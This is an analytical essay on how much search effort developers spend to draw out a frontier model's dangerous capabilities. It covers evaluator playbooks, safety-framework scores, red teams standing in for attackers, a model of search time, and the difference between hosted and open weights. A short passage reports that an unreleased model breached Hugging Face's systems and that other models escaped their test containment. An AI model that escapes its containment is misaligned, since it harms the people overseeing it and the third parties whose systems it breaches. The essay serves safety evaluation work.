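Its rules on protecting weights from theft describe the attacker more concretely, as a group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If a group like that spent six months on elicitation instead, it would have about 9,600 hours, 12 times as many as the five testers. A developer could therefore meet the 20-day guideline and still spend far less time on elicitation than its attackers.

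In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI says the effort should depend on the claim the test is meant to support. To compare models, evaluators should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses. To show what one model can do, they should use the strongest credible set-up, with the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest credible attack within a stated budget.

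OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.5, which did better on the company's simulated networks when the harness used compaction to preserve important material during long runs, so a harness without it would have understated the model's ability. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, the coding tool many users will have. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, evaluators should report it as a lower bound. AISI hopes its minimum informative budgets will prevent tests from ending this early.

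A capable user is a lower standard than a determined attacker, who may spend months building a harness that no ordinary customer would build. OpenAI also warns that testing with too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is, and accepts that building the best possible harness for every task and system is impractical for now. Both points are fair, but they leave evaluators to decide how long to keep looking for a better set-up.

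### What other developers promise

Most developers with a safety policy say they want to avoid underestimating their models, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this intention among the features such policies share. The details vary greatly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, and overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%.

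One criterion was whether a company explains why its elicitation is thorough enough to match realistic attackers. OpenAI scored 90%, and Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75% each, because they accept the principle and list some methods but give few quantities. Five companies scored zero.

Promises to repeat the tests were also uneven. Anthropic earned full marks for tying new tests to both elapsed time and increases in computing power. Naver, a South Korean internet company, committed to testing every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Microsoft promised new tests at least every six months, partly to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Seven of the 12 companies made no real commitment to a regular schedule, and seven said little or nothing about how improvements after training could raise a model's capabilities.

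Outside checks were weaker still. No company scored above 25% for letting third parties review its testing methods, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its policy promises. Anthropic replaced its policy while they were writing, so some of the company's scores may describe the older version.

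Reports on individual models give some idea of what developers do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the published reports on eight models with the EU code's requirements. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had described their elicitation techniques, but it found no mention of elicitation for the other five developers (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba).

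According to the comparison's summaries, even the three better reports cover only how long the models worked, not how long people spent looking for better methods. Google DeepMind, for example, reported giving Gemini 2.5 Pro either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours on tests of AI research. Both come to about 32 hours of model time, but these figures don't show how long people worked on the harness.

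### When a red team can stand in for attackers

According to Redwood Research, a developer that can't observe real attackers can substitute a red team that is at least as dangerous. In its example, the team is 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model and are probably each more skilled. If the team can't get dangerous help from the model, those attackers probably can't either.

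The substitution fails for the whole community of people who work on open models, because no developer can hire a team more capable than the entire field of machine learning research. The field's progress in harnesses and further training could make an open model far more dangerous over time. But Redwood points out that lone attackers have only the community's published methods, not its full abilities. The red team can read those methods too, so it can keep pace with such attackers.

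That works only if the team keeps testing. On release day, the red team and a lone attacker can read the same published research. Two years later, the attacker can download tools that thousands of people have since improved, and the original test result is out of date.

To stay ahead of attackers, testers may also need models or tools that attackers lack, as Barnett and Thiergart point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. If the weights leak or the developer releases them, attackers are in nearly the same position as testers. Nobody has measured whether a large laboratory's better training tools make up for the greater number of outsiders.

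Redwood's suggested remedies are to forecast how capabilities will improve and to repeat the tests as methods change. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers a method for one kind of forecast. A prompt that fails to defeat a model's safeguards on one try may still have a small chance of succeeding on another. By measuring this chance for each of 100 prompts that failed, researchers can estimate whether any of 100,000 similar prompts would succeed once the model is in use. Often, most of the risk comes from the few prompts most likely to succeed.

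This helps predict what happens when many people try the same sort of thing, but the 100 prompts and the 100,000 have to come from the same source. If someone invents a new kind of attack, the forecast has the same weakness as a curve fitted to one harness.

### A model of search time

A simple model shows how much the size of a search could matter. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a dangerous technique exists, and finding it takes 50,000 hours of work on average. If every hour has the same small chance of success, the chance of finding the technique within *E* hours is

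chance = 1 − e^(−*E*/50,000)

Only hours that try something new count towards *E*. The table applies the formula to several searches, including the ones described above:

| Search | Useful hours | Chance of finding the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Five testers for 20 business days | 800 | 1.6% |
| A large in-house effort | 5,000 | 9.5% |
| Ten professionals for six months | 9,600 | 17% |
| Open community, 500,000 hours, 90% duplicated | 50,000 | 63% |
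| Redwood's 100 contractors for a year | 200,000 | 98% |
| Open community, 500,000 hours, no duplication | 500,000 | Over 99.9% |

The contractors' figure is too high, because people in one organisation also repeat one another's work. If 90% of their hours were duplicates, their chance would fall to 33%.

For a developer about to release weights, the most important number is the chance that its own team misses the technique and the community then finds it. With a 5,000-hour team and no duplicated work in the community, that chance is about 90%. With 90% duplication it falls to 57%, which is still too high for a 5,000-hour search to be adequate.

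In reality, some techniques are much easier to find than others. Suppose the technique is equally likely to be easy, taking 5,000 hours to find on average, or hard, taking 500,000. The first 5,000 hours then have a 32% chance of success. If the search finds nothing in that time, the technique is probably hard, and the next 5,000 hours have only an 18% chance. A modest search is therefore worth more than the table shows if many easy finds remain, as they did when Palisade raised the InterCode-CTF score within weeks. A search that finds nothing is also less reassuring than it looks, because it mostly rules out easy techniques.

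Nobody has measured the average search time for any real technique. The cases are only a rough guide, because they record how long a successful search took but rarely how many people had already looked and failed.

### Access, AI searchers and missing research

Better access, such as fine-tuning rights, a version of the model without refusals and records of the model's reasoning, makes each hour more productive. If it made the 5,000-hour team four times as efficient, the team's chance of success would rise from 9.5% to 33%. If the technique requires a kind of access that the team lacks, no number of hours will be enough.

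Outside teams often have little access and little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They propose three levels of access. Testers at the lowest level can only query the model. At the middle level they can also see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and at the highest they can examine and fine-tune it freely. They argue that deeper access lets testers catch dangerous capabilities they would otherwise miss, but that it also raises the risk of leaks, takes up the developer's staff time and may delay a release. They think safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure reading rooms, can probably keep these risks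 manageable.

AI agents could do much of the searching. OpenAI reports that AISI's testers already used Codex to build the harness for an attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards. Suppose agents add 45,000 hours of work to the team's 5,000. If none of it is duplicated, the team's chance rises to 63%. But copies of the same model may keep trying the same approaches, and if 90% of the agents' work is duplicated, the chance is only 17%.

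Outsiders will have agents too. If agents made both sides ten times as productive, the team's chance of finding the technique would again be 63%. The community was already almost certain to find it, so the chance that only the community finds it would fall from 90% to 37%. Agents therefore help the smaller side more, at least when both sides have equally good ones. In practice, though, the community keeps searching after release with newer and better agents than the team had.

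Some techniques depend on research that nobody has done yet, so even a 500,000-hour search before release would have no chance of finding them. If the missing research appears a year after release and the community then spends 100,000 useful hours a year on the problem, the community would have an 86% chance of finding the technique within the following year. Test-time training on the ARC puzzles may have been an example, since it became widespread only after better language models were available.

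Only repeated testing can catch these techniques. It can be cheap, because testers can read about a new method instead of rediscovering it. For example, the harness that nearly doubled the CORE-Bench score cost $87 to run after somebody had thought of using it.

### Hosted models and released weights

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can still act on what a later test finds, as OpenAI's handling of Astra shows. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. After further tests, it concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this meant that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws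 in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The rating required stronger safeguards before release, and OpenAI could still add them. The extra tests may not have used any new technique, but they settled whether Astra had reached the Critical level.

Repeated testing leaves gaps. If a new technique is equally likely to appear at any time, a developer that tests every six months will be three months late on average. A three-month schedule like Naver's would halve the delay. Attackers may also keep a technique secret, in which case the developer has to find it independently or notice the misuse. And if someone steals the weights, the developer loses the advantages of hosting.

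The tests also carry some risk. Axios reports that OpenAI changed its safety practices partly because another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other developers' models have also escaped the closed environments meant to contain them during testing. A longer search with fewer safeguards gives a model more chances to escape.

After releasing a model's weights, a developer can still repeat its tests, warn people about what it finds, and be more careful with its next model, but it cannot withdraw the copies. Finding an elicitation technique before release is therefore worth much more for an open model than for a hosted one, which justifies a larger search.

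The search-time model can put rough numbers on this. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technique exists, searchers cost $100 an hour, and finding the technique before release is worth *V* dollars. The developer sets its budget in advance and should keep adding hours as long as each one is worth more than it costs. The best budget is then

hours = 50,000 × ln(0.2 × *V* / $5 million)

where $5 million is the cost of 50,000 hours.

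| Value of finding it before release | Best budget | Cost | Chance of finding it, if it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million or less | None | – | – |
| $50 million | 35,000 hours | $3.5 million | 50% |
| $250 million | 115,000 hours | $11.5 million | 90% |

The $50 million row might describe a hosted model, where the developer could still limit the damage later, and the $250 million row might describe an open model. These values are not excessive, given that OpenAI counts more than $1 billion of damage from a single incident as severe harm. A discovery that lowered the chance of such an incident by 25 percentage points would be worth $250 million. The budget matching that value is more than 1,500 times the prize pool of Palisade's first contest, but less than half of what DARPA offered in the AI Cyber Challenge.

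A technique that is harder to find doesn't always justify a larger search. If this one took 500,000 hours to find on average, the same $250 million would not justify any search, because each hour would have too small a chance of success. The developer of a hosted model can leave such techniques to later tests, but the developer of an open model has to allow for them by releasing only models that would stay below the danger threshold even if someone found a much better technique.

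The developer could also host the model for some months before releasing the weights. OpenAI already treats releasing an existing model's weights as a change that can require a new assessment. During those months, customers would try out prompts and harnesses at their own expense, and the developer could learn from them while it could still keep the weights private. Its own team could concentrate on fine-tuning, which most customers of a hosted model can't do freely. People who need open weights would have to wait, but each month would add outside searching that the developer could not have afforded to buy.
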